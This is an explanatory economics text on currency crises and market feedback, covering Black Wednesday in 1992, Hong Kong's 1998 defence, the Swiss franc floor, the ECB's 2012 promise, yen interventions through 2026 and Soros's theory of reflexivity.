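On 3 September the government said it would borrow 10 billion ECU (a unit based on a basket of European currencies) to buy pounds. The pound rose from about DM2.79 to DM2.8225 the next day, but was back at DM2.7860 by 9 September. The hedge fund manager George Soros, quoted by the lifestyle website Boss Hunting, recalls that the loan, worth nearly $15 billion, amused his team because they wanted to sell about that much. If he remembered correctly, the government, in trying to deter speculators, also told them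 how much they had to sell.

The Bank's dealers began to worry only on Monday 14 September, after Italy had devalued the lira by 7% over the weekend. *Britain's Last Currency Crisis* (Naef, 2022) quotes their daily reports. On 4 September they described sentiment as "a good deal more positive than earlier in the week", and on the 9th they saw "no real pressure on sterling". On the 14th they wrote that the market saw the pound as the next candidate for devaluation.

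Eichengreen and Naef measured the pressure on each currency with a daily index:

pressure = z(fall in the currency) + z(interest rate gap over Germany) + z(official purchases of the currency),

where z(x) is the day's value of x minus its average, divided by its standard deviation. The index gives these readings for four currencies:

| September 1992 | Britain | Italy | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
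| Friday 11 | 0.9 | 13.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Monday 14 | 1.5 | −2.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Tuesday 15 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 0.6 |
| Wednesday 16 | 49.7 | 30.6 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Thursday 17 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 10.1 |
| Tuesday 22 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 10.8 | 14.2 |

Britain's reading on 16 September was the highest for any of the twelve currencies between 1986 and 1995, about 35 standard deviations above the average.

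The low readings before then match the dealers' mood, but the index does not measure how close a currency is to its floor. On 9 September Britain's reading was only 0.9, yet the pound was 0.3% above the point at which the Bank would have to buy without limit. The reading of 49.7 also reflects the defence as much as the attack, because official purchases contributed the most to it. If the government had given up early that morning, the reading would have been far lower. On the 17th, after the Bank had stopped buying, the reading was 0.2 although the pound was falling fast.

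### 15 and 16 September, hour by hour

On Tuesday the 15th the *Financial Times* reported Downing Street's assurance that the chance of a change in ERM rates was "zero". Traders could learn little from this, since a government has to deny that it will devalue until it does. The Bank spent $788 million that day, but the pound still fell by more than 1% and closed at DM2.7812, a tenth of a percent above the floor. Rumours were already circulating that the Bundesbank had wanted other currencies to devalue along with the lira, but most money-market dealers still thought that Britain would raise interest rates only if France voted no.

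By 8 pm news agencies were carrying a summary of an interview in which Helmut Schlesinger, the Bundesbank's president, suggested that a wider realignment would have been more effective. The Bundesbank said the text was unauthorised. According to the Bank of England, the article that appeared the next day did not mention a wider realignment, but Schlesinger later wrote that he could not deny what he had said. Only the Bundesbank could create marks without limit, and traders could infer that it would rather let the pound devalue than spend heavily to support it.

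Soros read the remarks as a "clarion call for everyone to get out of sterling", according to *How the market overwhelmed the central banks* (Jaffe and Machan, 1992). In a 2015 speech quoted by Tunguz (2021), Stanley Druckenmiller, who worked for Soros, recalled telling him that he would sell $5.5 billion worth of pounds that night, which meant putting the whole fund into one trade. Soros told him to go to 200%, according to Balsbaugh's *The pound my part in its downfall*, a memoir of working on the Morgan Stanley trading desk that helped finance the fund.

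According to the Bank's dealers, the pound traded below its floor overnight. At 8 am on Wednesday it was just above the floor, at DM2.7794. The Bank usually bought in secret, but this time it bought £325 million openly by 8:30 am and another £300 million soon afterwards. By 9 am it had spent more than £1 billion. William Allen, who ran the operation, wrote four days later that the Bundesbank and the Banque de France had bought another £150 million without revealing that they were using British money. The Bank bought openly to show resolve, but this also let every trader see that £1 billion had raised the price only briefly, and infer that a great many others must be selling.

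The Bank normally announced changes in interest rates at 9:45 am, but that morning it announced nothing. It also skipped an early round of lending to the money market, and dealers there concluded that the authorities were stalling. Naef attributes the delay to an argument within the government over homeowners. Traders did not know about the argument, but they had reason to doubt that ministers would do whatever was needed to defend the pound. Shortly after 10 am, rates on loans between banks implied that the official rate would rise by two percentage points. Few dealers expected a larger rise, except perhaps a very brief one, because the economy could not bear it.

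At 11:00 the government raised the rate from 10% to 12%, exactly the increase that lenders had priced in, and did not say how long the increase would last. The pound stayed at its floor. Balsbaugh's desk noticed what looked like Soros buying futures that would pay if interest rates fell, and copied him. The memoir gets some dates wrong, and the desk was guessing who the buyer was. If it guessed right, Soros was already betting that the 12% rate would not last, and other traders were following him, as small traders do in Corsetti and colleagues' model when they can see a large trader's moves.

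At noon the Bank said it would lend to the money market at 2:30 pm but did not name the rate, which left room for another increase. The interest rate on one-month loans between banks rose from about 14% at 12:45 pm to 18% soon after 2 pm. At 2:15 pm the government announced that the Bank's lending rate would be 15% from the next day.

Borrowing pounds at 15% a year costs only 0.3% a week. A trader who expected a 10% fall if the peg broke needed just a 3% chance of a break within the week to break even. The Bank wrote in its account of the crisis that the cost of betting against a currency had little effect when a devaluation might be days away.

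The Bank had to buy fewer pounds after the second announcement, but the pound stayed at its floor. Higher interest rates normally push down share and government bond prices, but both rose because investors now expected Britain to devalue and then cut rates. Late that afternoon banks asked more than 20% to lend for a month but only about 11.5% to lend for a year, so they clearly did not expect the 15% rate to last.

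Allen noted that the Bank had advised ministers to leave the ERM during the day, but John Major, the prime minister, kept to his usual diary to give an impression of normality. The Bundesbank insisted on the rule that central banks had to keep buying at the floor. The delay therefore gave traders more hours to sell pounds to the Bank at a price few still believed in. At 4 pm the Bank told other central banks that Britain was leaving. Norman Lamont, the chancellor, announced it just after 7:30 pm and cancelled the rise in interest rates to 15%. By 30 September the pound was worth DM2.51, nearly 10% below its old floor.

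### What the defence cost and what Soros gained

People often confuse several figures from the crisis:

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About $22 billion | Foreign currency sold on 16 September |
| Almost $40 billion | Foreign currency sold in August and September |
| £3.3 billion | Shortfall in the value of the reserves, compared with not intervening |
| £800 million | Money lost supporting the pound between April and September |
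| $1.5 billion | One month's gain for Soros and his investors on all their bets |

The Bank received pounds in exchange for the $22 billion, so the sum itself was not a loss, as The Independent explained to readers that week. The Bank lost money because those pounds then fell in value. For example, if it sold DM2.778 billion at the floor, it received £1 billion. Buying the marks back at the 30 September rate would have cost £1.107 billion, a loss of £107 million. If the pound had recovered, the Bank could have made a profit.

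The estimate of £3.3 billion, or $4.9 billion, comes from applying this reasoning to the whole defence. According to Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM*, officials calculated what the reserves would have been worth without any intervention on Black Wednesday or in the run-up to it, then subtracted their actual value at later dates. The result depends on the date chosen. The catalogue entry for the Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) gives £3.3 billion as of February 1994, while the entry for the Treasury's *The cost of intervention* (2005) gives $4.19 billion for August 1992 to the start of April 1993. A Treasury minister told Parliament in March 1994 that no unambiguous estimate was possible (Hansard, 1994).

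Central Banking's *Treasury papers reveal Black Wednesday losses* lists the £800 million as a further loss. The Independent's *Britain's exit from ERM on Black Wednesday cost £4bn* may have reached its total by adding the two figures. Adding them risks counting some money twice, since a comparison with untouched reserves already includes any loss on the currency the Bank sold.

The public did not learn the scale of the defence until 2005. Citing official papers, The Herald reported that the reserves, after subtracting the government's foreign-currency debts, fell from $18 billion to minus $16 billion over August and September. The published figures showed a fall of only $2 billion. The government hid part of the change with about $12.5 billion of forward swaps, in which it received foreign currency immediately and agreed to return it later. It then had to buy foreign currency quietly to rebuild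 the reserves, which the Bank feared would push the pound down again.

Soros's reported gain of $1.5 billion is a separate figure from Britain's loss. Jaffe and Machan reported that he had sold about $7 billion worth of pounds short, while Torode, in *The missionary in Mr Money*, puts the bet at $10 billion. A 10% fall in the pound would earn $700 million on the smaller position. The $1.5 billion also includes returns from his bets on the mark, the French franc, British shares, and German and French bonds.

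Soros was the most prominent of many sellers. Jaffe and Machan put the gains of two other hedge fund managers, Bruce Kovner and Paul Tudor Jones, at about $300 million and $250 million. Seven large American banks together earned over $800 million more than usual from currency trading that quarter. Investment funds and multinational companies had started selling to protect themselves, and the banks that handled their orders saw the pressure building and began to sell on their own account. This sequence does not suggest that the others simply followed Soros.

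### France and Sweden

The attack moved to the French franc the next day. France spent about $35 billion defending it between 17 and 25 September, then bought almost exactly that amount back over the following 23 trading days. Naef calculates that France made a profit of more than 1 billion francs, because it had bought its currency while it was cheap. The defence succeeded, but its size is less certain, because Naef also puts the marks sold at 71.7 billion francs, which is only about $15 billion at the exchange rate he uses for the profit.

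France raised a key interest rate by 2.5 percentage points on 23 September, only slightly more than the British increase that had failed at 11 am a week earlier. The main difference was German support. The Bundesbank joined France in publicly defending the franc and bought francs before the currency reached its floor, whereas it had bought pounds for its own account only when the rules required it to. Germany needed France for the planned single currency, and traders could see that. French voters had also narrowly approved the Maastricht Treaty, but this did not end the pressure by itself, and the index for France reached 14.2 two days after the vote. The franc came under attack again in July 1993. The Bundesbank spent about DM47 billion supporting it in two days, and European governments then widened the ERM's bands.

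Sweden was outside the ERM but had pegged the krona on its own, and its central bank readily raised interest rates to defend the peg. It raised its marginal lending rate to banks to 75% on 9 September and 500% on 16 September. At an annual rate of 500%, borrowing kronor for a week costs 9.6%. A trader who expects the krona to fall 10% if the peg breaks therefore needs to be about 96% sure that it will break within the week, compared with 3% in Britain.

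The krona survived September. But a rate this high cannot last long, because it hurts ordinary borrowers and banks as well as speculators, and the Swedish government had already had to rescue some banks. Sweden spent almost $57 billion on intervention during the crisis of 1992 and 1993. This equaled 40% of its liquid liabilities, a measure of the money and deposits in an economy, compared with 2.3% for Britain's net spending. Sweden also lacked the support from other central banks that Denmark, an ERM member, later received, and it let the krona float in November. Sweden's experience makes it doubtful that raising the British rate to 15% one day earlier would have saved the pound for long.

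### Did Schlesinger's remarks cause the crisis?

Naef (2022), in *A small remark with big consequences*, calls the remarks "friendly fire" and argues that Britain could have stayed in the ERM without them. His main evidence is timing. Pressure on the pound was moderate when London closed on Tuesday but had surged by Wednesday morning, and there is no written record of anything other than the interview in those few hours that could have caused this.

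Naef also built a counterfactual by deleting the British index after 15 September and forecasting it for the next twelve days. He used a statistical model of how the British index moved during 1992 together with the index for France, Italy, Portugal and Spain, the gap between British and German interest rates, and the exchange rate between the dollar and the mark. The model predicted substantial pressure on the pound, but far less than occurred. Naef urges caution about such exercises, but he concludes from this one that nothing else would have forced Britain out at that point.

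The timing evidence is stronger than the counterfactual. The model was fitted to months in which the pound had never collapsed, so it could not forecast a collapse, with or without the remarks. If attacks begin suddenly once conditions cross a threshold, as Morris and Shin argue, a forecast based on calm months will show calm right up to the attack. The model also used data from the other countries after 15 September, which Britain's exit and the remarks had affected.

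Other accounts put more weight on the pound's value and on German interest rates. Eichengreen and Naef review both explanations and add the weakness of the dollar. Investors leaving the dollar tended to buy marks, which pulled the mark up against the other ERM currencies. Eichengreen and Naef estimate that a fall in the dollar from DM1.60 to DM1.40 put four times as much pressure on these currencies as a one-percentage-point rise in the Bundesbank's rate. To stay above its floor against the mark, the pound had to rise above $2 in early September, a level most people thought too high.

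Budd doubts that the pound was overvalued, noting that from 1997 it settled at around DM2.95, the rate at which Britain had joined. But a rate that suits a growing economy may be too high for one in recession with an interest rate tied to Germany's. Events after the exit also support the traders' view that Britain would be better off outside the ERM. The government cut interest rates to 7% by the end of 1992, output recovered the following year, and underlying inflation stayed between 1.5% and 3.5% for the next decade. OMFIF (2017) reported that Lord Turnbull, who ran the Treasury's monetary department while Britain was a member, called the attempt to stay in "the most stupid decision" he had seen in 40 years but thought that leaving was good for the economy.

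Schlesinger's remarks best explain why the attack came that night, and they were enough to set it off because Britain's recession was in conflict with German interest rates. Lamont counted at least five occasions on which senior Bundesbank figures or sources had undermined the pound, and it had survived the earlier ones. But by the evening of 15 September the lira had just been devalued, the French vote was five days away and the pound was almost at its floor. Soros already knew Schlesinger's opinion, having met him on 8 September and come away convinced that the lira and the pound would soon fall. The news agencies made that opinion public, so each trader now knew that the others had heard it too.

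It is harder to say whether Britain could have held on until the French vote, or for much longer. Budd thinks the question of whether Britain could have avoided the attack cannot be separated from the question of whether it could have survived one, because traders decide whether to attack by judging whether the peg will survive.

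## Defending a price with purchases and promises

A government that defends a price also reveals how long it is willing to do so. Britain's two interest rate rises on 16 September 1992 made selling pounds more expensive, but lenders could see that ministers would not keep rates at 15% for long. Authorities elsewhere have tried to avoid this problem with automatic rules, promises of unlimited intervention and surprise purchases, and traders have adapted to each.

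### What traders learn from a costly defence

Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006), in *Signaling in a Global Game*, added a costly defence to Morris and Shin's model. The central bank, which knows the strength of the peg, θ, first decides whether to raise interest rates, and traders see the new rate before they attack or hold. Keeping the peg is worth θ minus the share of traders who attack, and giving it up is worth nothing. Raising rates has a cost, C, whatever happens next. The argument has four steps:

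1. If θ is below C, the peg is worth less than the cost of defending it, so the central bank does not raise rates.
2. If θ is high, few traders will attack, so the central bank does not need to raise rates.
3. Only a central bank of middling strength raises rates, and traders who see a rise can infer this.
4. A peg of middling strength survives if most traders hold and falls if most attack. Each trader therefore still has to guess how the others will react to the rise.

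Suppose again that attacking costs 25% of what success would bring and that estimates may be wrong by up to 0.1, and let C be 0.3. If traders ignore interest rates, raising them achieves nothing, so no central bank does it, and the peg falls whenever θ is below 0.75, as in the earlier example.

Now suppose that everybody expects traders to hold after a rate rise. Central banks with θ between 0.3 and 0.42 raise rates, and nobody attacks them. Stronger ones survive without a rise, because traders now also learn from the absence of one. A trader who estimates θ at 0.38 knows that it is between 0.28 and 0.48. If rates have not risen, θ must be either below 0.3, where the peg falls, or above 0.42, where it survives. The lower part is a quarter of the remaining range, so this trader just breaks even by attacking, and anybody with a higher estimate holds.

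Traders could also take a rate rise as a sign of distress and attack after it, unless they are certain that the peg can survive any attack. A central bank with a θ of 0.8 would then lose its peg by raising rates.

| Strength of the peg | Traders ignore a rise | Traders hold after a rise | Traders attack after a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| 0.35 | Falls | Survives by raising rates | Falls |
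| 0.5 | Falls | Survives without a rise | Falls |
| 0.8 | Survives | Survives without a rise | Survives only without a rise |

Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, because whether the defence works, and even whether it is worth trying, depends on traders' expectations. The trap remains if each trader sees the policy slightly differently, or if the measure costs the government money but costs traders nothing. It disappears if the central bank faces one large trader, who doesn't have to guess how others will react.

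The model cannot predict which reaction traders will settle on, but it does predict that only governments in a small middle range will mount a costly defence, and that this range shrinks as traders' information improves. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan set out this prediction in *Coordination and Policy Traps*, an earlier version of the paper. In the example, cutting the largest error in traders' information from 0.1 to 0.01 narrows the range from 0.30–0.42 to 0.30–0.31.

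A government can raise interest rates without showing traders how worried officials are if the rises happen automatically whenever people sell the currency. Hong Kong had a system of this kind.

### Hong Kong's automatic defence and the double play

Hong Kong fixes its dollar at about 7.8 to the US dollar through a currency board, which must match every change in the money it issues with an equal change in its foreign reserves. When a bank sells Hong Kong dollars to the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the territory's central bank, the HKMA pays in US dollars and takes the Hong Kong dollars out of circulation. In the late 1990s banks normally held only HK$2–3 billion in the accounts they used to pay one another, so quite small sales left them short of cash and pushed up the interest rate they charged each other.

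This defence worked in October 1997. On the 23rd the overnight rate reached almost 300% a year, or about 0.8% a day, and speculators stopped selling. Norman Chan, who later ran the HKMA, recalled in the HKMA's *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019) that one-month rates then stayed above 10% for months. Property prices fell by almost half within a year.

Traders had seen how the rule worked and could plan around it. In the first months of 1998, hedge funds borrowed about HK$30 billion while interest rates were still fairly low, so a later jump would not hurt them. They also sold Hong Kong share-index futures, which would pay if the stock market fell. Selling the currency would then raise interest rates and drive down shares, a strategy officials called the double play.

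Yam (1998), in *Defending Hong Kong's Monetary Stability*, a speech by the HKMA's chief executive, estimated that the funds had sold 80,000 futures contracts. Each contract gained HK$50 for every point that the index fell, so a 1,000-point fall would have earned them

80,000 × HK$50 × 1,000 = HK$4 billion.

Hong Kong interest rates were about five percentage points above American ones, so holding HK$30 billion cost the funds just over HK$4 million a day. A 1,000-point fall in the index would have earned them HK$4 billion, enough to cover that cost for more than two and a half years, but a 1,000-point rise would have lost them the same amount. Unlike the one-way bet that a peg offers, this bet could therefore lose heavily, and the government could make it fail by buying shares.

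According to *Monetary Stability*, a chapter of the HKMA's 1998 annual report, heavy selling of Hong Kong dollars in early August left the amount of money in the banking system unchanged. Overnight rates rose only to 6–7% instead of spiking. The government was running a deficit and needed Hong Kong dollars to pay its bills, so the HKMA bought more than HK$30 billion with foreign reserves, and the government put the money back into circulation.

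Officials said they made the purchases for budget reasons, but the purchases also kept other traders from seeing the selling in interest rates. Tarashev (2003), in *Currency Crises and the Informational Role of Interest Rates*, argues that an authority trading in the market may be able to manage a crisis by changing what traders can learn from prices.

### Ten days of buying shares

On Friday 14 August 1998, the heads of Hong Kong's three largest stockbrokers went to a breakfast meeting called at short notice and found Chan there alone. He told them to open accounts for the HKMA, whose reserve fund had never directly owned shares, and started buying the same day. The index rose by 564 points, or 8.5%. Chan had his dealers ask around the market why it had risen, and nobody mentioned the government.

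Officials announced the operation that evening, so the government had the advantage of surprise on only the first of the ten days. After that, traders knew they could sell to a very large buyer. On 28 August, the last day, share sales reached a record HK$79 billion, nearly all of them to the government. By then it had spent HK$118 billion, or 18% of its reserve fund, on shares in 33 companies. The index closed at 7,830, up 18% over the operation. A trader who had sold one futures contract on the 14th and held the position had lost about HK$60,000, but one who had sold earlier in the year, at higher prices, may still have been ahead.

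The purchases stopped the fall, but they did not drive the speculators out by themselves. More than 100,000 futures contracts were still open after the operation ended. Chan tried to trap short sellers by asking the clearing house to insist on delivery of the shares within two days, but it allowed five. Hedge funds lost heavily on Russian bonds after Russia defaulted on 17 August, and their banks withdrew credit and forced them to close positions throughout Asia. By the end of October most had left Hong Kong. Without the default they might have attacked again, as Chan feared.

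The operation drew strong criticism. According to Yam, the free-market economist Milton Friedman thought Hong Kong had "simply gone crazy". Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, doubted that officials could tell manipulation from ordinary speculation. *Government Stock Market Intervention* (1999), from the investor website Webb-site, made a similar point. The South China Morning Post (1998) reported that Standard & Poor's cut Hong Kong's credit rating from A+ to A because of the share purchases.

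Yam replied that the government had no view on the right level for the market and wanted only to stop manipulation. This is hard to reconcile with Chan's claim of success, since he cited the index ending at 7,830 rather than the 4,000 he believed the speculators wanted. Greenspan's doubt also looks stronger because interest rates had barely moved. The economy was shrinking and property prices were collapsing, so someone who simply expected shares to fall would have held the same futures as a manipulator.

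The technical changes of September 1998 dealt with the weakness in the rule itself. In *Strengthening of Currency Board Arrangements in Hong Kong* (1998), the HKMA undertook to sell banks US dollars at a fixed rate of 7.75 Hong Kong dollars. It also let them borrow cash overnight against government paper backed by foreign reserves. A bank could borrow against the first half of its paper at a base rate, but paid at least five percentage points more to borrow against the rest. Small sales of the currency would therefore no longer make interest rates spike, though a large outflow still would.

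According to the Hong Kong yearbook chapter *Financial and Monetary Affairs*, the banks' combined balance was heading for minus HK$7.5 billion on 16 September, days after the reform, yet the overnight rate rose no higher than 9.25%. A senior official conceded in the South China Morning Post's *HKMA reform poses worry* that the reform could mislead investors into thinking Hong Kong was no longer willing to bear high interest rates.

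The government then had to sell its shares to people who knew that it wanted to sell. A second article by Chan, also called HKMA's *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019), explains the difficulty. With a fixed timetable, the government would have had to keep selling even if the market fell. If it had decided when to sell as it went along, traders would have kept guessing which shares it would sell next. A large discount would have attracted buyers who planned to resell immediately.

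In November 1999 the government put part of its shareholding into a fund that tracked the whole index, and gave small investors bonus units if they kept their units for one or two years. It sold more shares through a standing offer priced at the day's average. Professional traders profited from this offer only when the market closed above its average, so they bought mostly on rising days, when extra shares disrupted the market least. By 2002 the government had received HK$140.4 billion and still held HK$51.3 billion of shares. We can conclude from the profit that the government bought cheaply, but not that the peg would have broken without the purchases.

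### Holding down the Swiss franc

A central bank holding down a strong currency sells its own money, which it can create, so it cannot run out the way a central bank supporting a weak currency can run out of foreign reserves. The calculation behind Krugman's model therefore does not apply.

Before the crisis, one euro was worth about 1.50 Swiss francs. In the summer of 2011, investors worried about the euro bought so many francs that the euro fell close to one franc. Swiss exporters were losing customers. On 6 September the Swiss National Bank announced that it would not let the euro fall below 1.20 francs and would buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency. The rate moved to 1.20 within minutes and stayed at or above that level for more than three years.

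The promise still had a limit, because the bank kept the foreign currency it bought. By the end of 2014 it held roughly 500 billion francs' worth, about three-quarters of Switzerland's annual output. Every 10% rise in the franc would cost it about 50 billion francs. Each purchase to defend the floor therefore added to what the bank could lose by abandoning it, and the European Central Bank was about to start a large programme of bond purchases that would weaken the euro further. Like the government in Obstfeld's model, the Swiss National Bank was able to continue its defence but had to decide whether doing so was worthwhile.

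The Swiss National Bank abandoned its floor for the euro against the franc without warning on 15 January 2015. The franc rose by as much as 30% against the euro within minutes and settled near one franc per euro. The bank lost about 50 billion francs in the first half of that year.

The bank could hardly have given notice. If it had said that the floor would end in a week, everybody would have bought francs at 1.20 before then. Traders reason backward in the same way in Krugman's model, which is why the attack comes early. Three days before the floor ended, the bank's vice-chairman had called it a cornerstone of policy. Traders could learn as little from that statement as they had from Downing Street's assurance in 1992.

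### The European Central Bank's unused promise

The European Central Bank (ECB) made a similar promise about government bonds in 2012. Investors feared that Spain and Italy might default or leave the euro, and in late July they demanded more than 7.5% a year to lend to Spain for ten years. Such fears can be self-fulfilling, because a government that refinances €100 billion at 7% instead of 3% pays an extra €4 billion a year, which makes default more likely and justifies the higher rate.

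The ECB had already bought more than €200 billion of bonds since 2010, but it had called the purchases temporary and limited. An investor who expected them to stop could treat them as a chance to sell. On 26 July 2012 Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, said it would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the ECB announced a programme to buy bonds of any country that accepted conditions set by the euro area's rescue fund. The bonds would have one to three years left to run, and the ECB fixed no limit in advance on how much it would buy. Spain's ten-year rate fell to about 5.3% by the end of the year, and the ECB never bought any bonds under this programme.

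In the earlier two-trader example, the promise is like raising reserves from 10, where a joint attack is profitable, to 20, where no attack is. The ECB could create any quantity of euros and had now said that it would, so bondholders had less reason to sell and the ECB did not have to buy. Such a promise works only if the government can pay its debts at ordinary interest rates; otherwise, the central bank will end up owning the bonds.

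Other measures may have helped, such as governments' agreement in June to move towards joint supervision of banks. Because no country applied to the programme, nobody found out whether the ECB would have stopped buying bonds if a government had broken the conditions. The head of the Bundesbank opposed the programme, and German plaintiffs challenged it in court. Investors who bought Spanish bonds therefore had to price the promise of rescue without knowing its exact limits.

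### Ambushes and warnings in the yen market

Japan has no peg, but its finance ministry buys yen when it thinks the currency is falling too fast. It pays in dollars, so it faces the weak-currency problem of limited reserves. Its recent operations show what it can still achieve against traders who have studied its habits.

For years Japanese officials graded their warnings, so traders who understood the wording knew roughly how long they could keep selling yen. In November 2025 officials went from saying they were watching markets with "a high sense of urgency" to promising "appropriate action". They had threatened "decisive action" before intervening in 2024, and one strategist quoted in The Straits Times' *Yen rises as Japan ramps up intervention warning* inferred from the milder wording that intervention was still some way off. Others named 160 yen to the dollar as the likely trigger.

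On 30 April 2026 Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said that decisive action was approaching, and Japan bought yen within hours. The yen rose by as much as 3%. The Business Times' *Yen jumps sharply as Japan warns it is ready to intervene again* reports that it jumped again the next day after Atsushi Mimura, the ministry's top currency official, remarked that the holidays had only just started. His remark moved the yen because Japan had just intervened. Japan reportedly spent 11.7 trillion yen over those weeks, but by late July the currency was at its weakest in about 40 years.

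Officials then changed tactics. The Straits Times' *Japan shifting to ambush intervention tactics against yen speculators, sources say* (2026) reported on 2 July that they would stop signalling their intentions and avoid suggesting any level that would trigger intervention. On 30 July, with the dollar near 164 yen, Japan bought a record 7.98 trillion yen in one day. It acted the day before a Bank of Japan interest rate decision, rather than after one as it usually did. The United States joined in on 31 July, in the first joint support for the yen since 1998. Japan bought 15.4 trillion yen (about $97 billion) over three days, according to official figures in The Business Times' *Japan says three-day intervention lifted yen in summer*.

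The amounts were only partly secret. Herald Business' *Japan, US estimated to have jointly intervened in forex market* reported that within a day Japanese newspapers had used the central bank's published cash forecasts to estimate purchases of 6–7 trillion yen. But traders did not learn of a third day of buying until November.

The dollar fell to about 155 yen by 3 August and briefly to 152 in September. A trader who had borrowed yen at 163 to the dollar and had to buy them back at 155 lost about 5%. If dollars paid 2.5 percentage points more interest than yen, that loss equalled two years of extra interest, and a trader who had borrowed ten dollars for each dollar of their own lost half their capital. But the surprise did not make the trade less attractive to newcomers, who could sell yen at 155, collect the same interest and gain another 3% if the dollar went back to 160.

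By early November the dollar was back at 158 yen. On 12 November Mimura said it was "too early" to forget the summer, but the yen stayed weaker than the day before, according to The Straits Times' *Japan top currency diplomat says yen’s recent fall ‘too rapid’* (2026). On 2 December the dollar reached 161.50. The summer's purchases had more effect than the spring's, but they were also larger and had American help, so comparing them does not reveal how much surprise added to the effect.

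American help also matters because the United States can create the dollars that Japan has to sell, as Germany could create the marks that France needed in 1992. Japan can also borrow dollars from the Federal Reserve against its American government bonds, but it has to repay them. Japan's reserves fell from $1.09 trillion at the end of July to $985 billion at the end of October. The Business Times' *Japan's yen defence faces scrutiny as intervention bar rises* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's strategists took this as a reason to expect no intervention while the dollar stayed in the low 160s. They discussed a level near 164, about where Japan had acted in July, as the next test. Officials had stopped naming a trigger, but traders could infer one from the officials' actions.

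Hedge funds had cut their bets against the yen by more than half, so another surprise intervention would have caught fewer of them. Much of the pressure now came from a generally strong dollar. One analyst warned that a failed intervention could damage credibility for a long time. Katayama and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met online on 3 December and repeated that they were ready to act, according to *Japan, U.S. Share High Vigilance over Weak Yen*.

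## When prices change the thing they measure

Traders in the yen market studied Japanese officials to guess when the officials would next buy. Officials also study traders, because a market price combines what many investors know. But a fall in a bank's share price can weaken the bank, and the prospect of official help can push the price up again. George Soros based a theory of markets on how prices change what they measure. Economists have worked out how much officials can still learn from a price once traders expect them to act on it.

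### Soros's theory and one full loop

Soros introduced his idea of reflexivity in a 1987 book, *The Alchemy of Finance*, and restated it in an academic journal article, *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014). He argues that people try both to understand their situation, which he calls the cognitive function, and to change it to their advantage, which he calls the manipulative function. Each function interferes with the other. Anyone can check whether it is raining, because nobody's opinion affects the weather. But telling someone "I love you" may change how that person behaves, which may change the speaker's own feelings, so there is no fixed fact to check the statement against.

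Investors judging a bank are in the second position. Take a bank whose shares are worth $10 billion and which owes $100 billion in short-term loans. A false rumour about bad mortgages takes 10% off the share price. Lenders who treat the share price as a guide to the bank's health then charge more when they renew their loans, say an extra 0.05 percentage points for every 10% that the shares have lost. This costs the bank $50 million a year. If investors value the bank at ten times its annual profit, the shares lose another $500 million, or 5% of their original value. Lenders respond to this fall too, which takes off another 2.5%, and so on. The total fall is

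10% / (1 − 0.5) = 20%,

where 0.5 is the feedback, meaning the further fall that each 1% fall causes.

By the end the bank is paying an extra $100 million a year in interest, so it really is worth $1 billion less. The rumour was false, but half of the fall in the share price is now justified, and investors who believed the rumour can point to lower profits as evidence. If lenders had charged an extra 0.1 percentage points instead, the feedback would be 1, so each fall would cause another just as large, and nothing in the loop would stop this before the shares became worthless. This feedback changes what companies earn, whereas the fund managers whose selling rules created endogenous risk in 1987 could drive share prices down without affecting earnings.

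Soros calls a self-reinforcing loop like this positive feedback. Negative feedback works against it. For example, an investor who knows that the mortgages are sound can buy a bank worth at least $9 billion for $8 billion. Booms follow the same pattern. When banks lend more freely, property prices rise, fewer borrowers default and lending looks safer, so banks lend more. Soros thinks the recurring mistake is to treat the value of the property as independent of the supply of credit. He writes that in the 1970s banks judged countries like Brazil by ratios such as debt to national output. Lending improved these ratios and attracted more lending, until American interest rates rose in 1980 and the boom collapsed two years later.

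### Is the theory old, or impossible to test?

Some critics say Soros is stating the obvious, and he partly agrees. He names several forerunners, including John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to guessing the winner of a beauty contest, and the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies. But he replies that economists have gone to great lengths to ignore something so obvious.

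That is unfair to the economists who study currency crises, since Obstfeld modelled self-fulfilling attacks in the 1980s, long before Soros's article. His model also counts against Soros's claim that reflexivity could not exist without error, because traders who attack when they correctly expect others to attack are not mistaken about anything. Soros's account of bubbles does require error, because a boom that everybody understood would end at once.

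The charge that nobody can test the theory is harder to answer. According to Soros, a boom may run its full course, stop early or survive a setback and grow stronger, but his model doesn't predict when any of these will happen, so almost any price chart would fit it. He replies that markets can be used to test his theory against the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices tend towards a correct value and depart from it only at random. He also says he tests his ideas whenever he bets against the market, and that this worked for him in traded markets but not in private companies, whose shares he could not easily sell. His record shows he was good at judging markets, but we can't tell from it how much of his success came from the theory and how much from his skill or luck in applying it. He concedes in the same article that both his theory and the orthodox one are pseudo-scientific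 by the strict standards of his teacher, the philosopher Karl Popper.

The article appeared in a special issue with responses from 18 scholars, according to INET Oxford, a research institute. Soros had proposed that the social sciences adopt different methods from physics because only they study thinking participants. He retreated after reading one of the responses, Beinhocker (2013), and accepted that reflexivity might lie on a spectrum that includes non-human systems. He had already asked whether a computerised trading program counts as a thinking participant, but left the question open. Frydman and Goldberg (2013), in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, argue that mathematical models can allow for errors of unknown probability and remain empirical.

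The theory of reflexivity as a whole may be too loose to test, but researchers can test a particular feedback loop. For example, they can measure how much more lenders charge a bank after its shares fall, and estimate whether the strength of the feedback is closer to 0.1 or to 1.

### A price that fits two different banks

Governments are part of these loops too. Soros gives the example of the euro area before 2008, where regulators treated every member government's bonds as riskless and let banks hold them without setting capital aside. Banks bought the bonds of weaker governments to earn slightly more interest, and the gap between countries' interest rates almost disappeared. Cheap credit fed property booms in the weaker countries. Interest rates were little use as a warning about those countries, partly because official policy had pushed the rates together.

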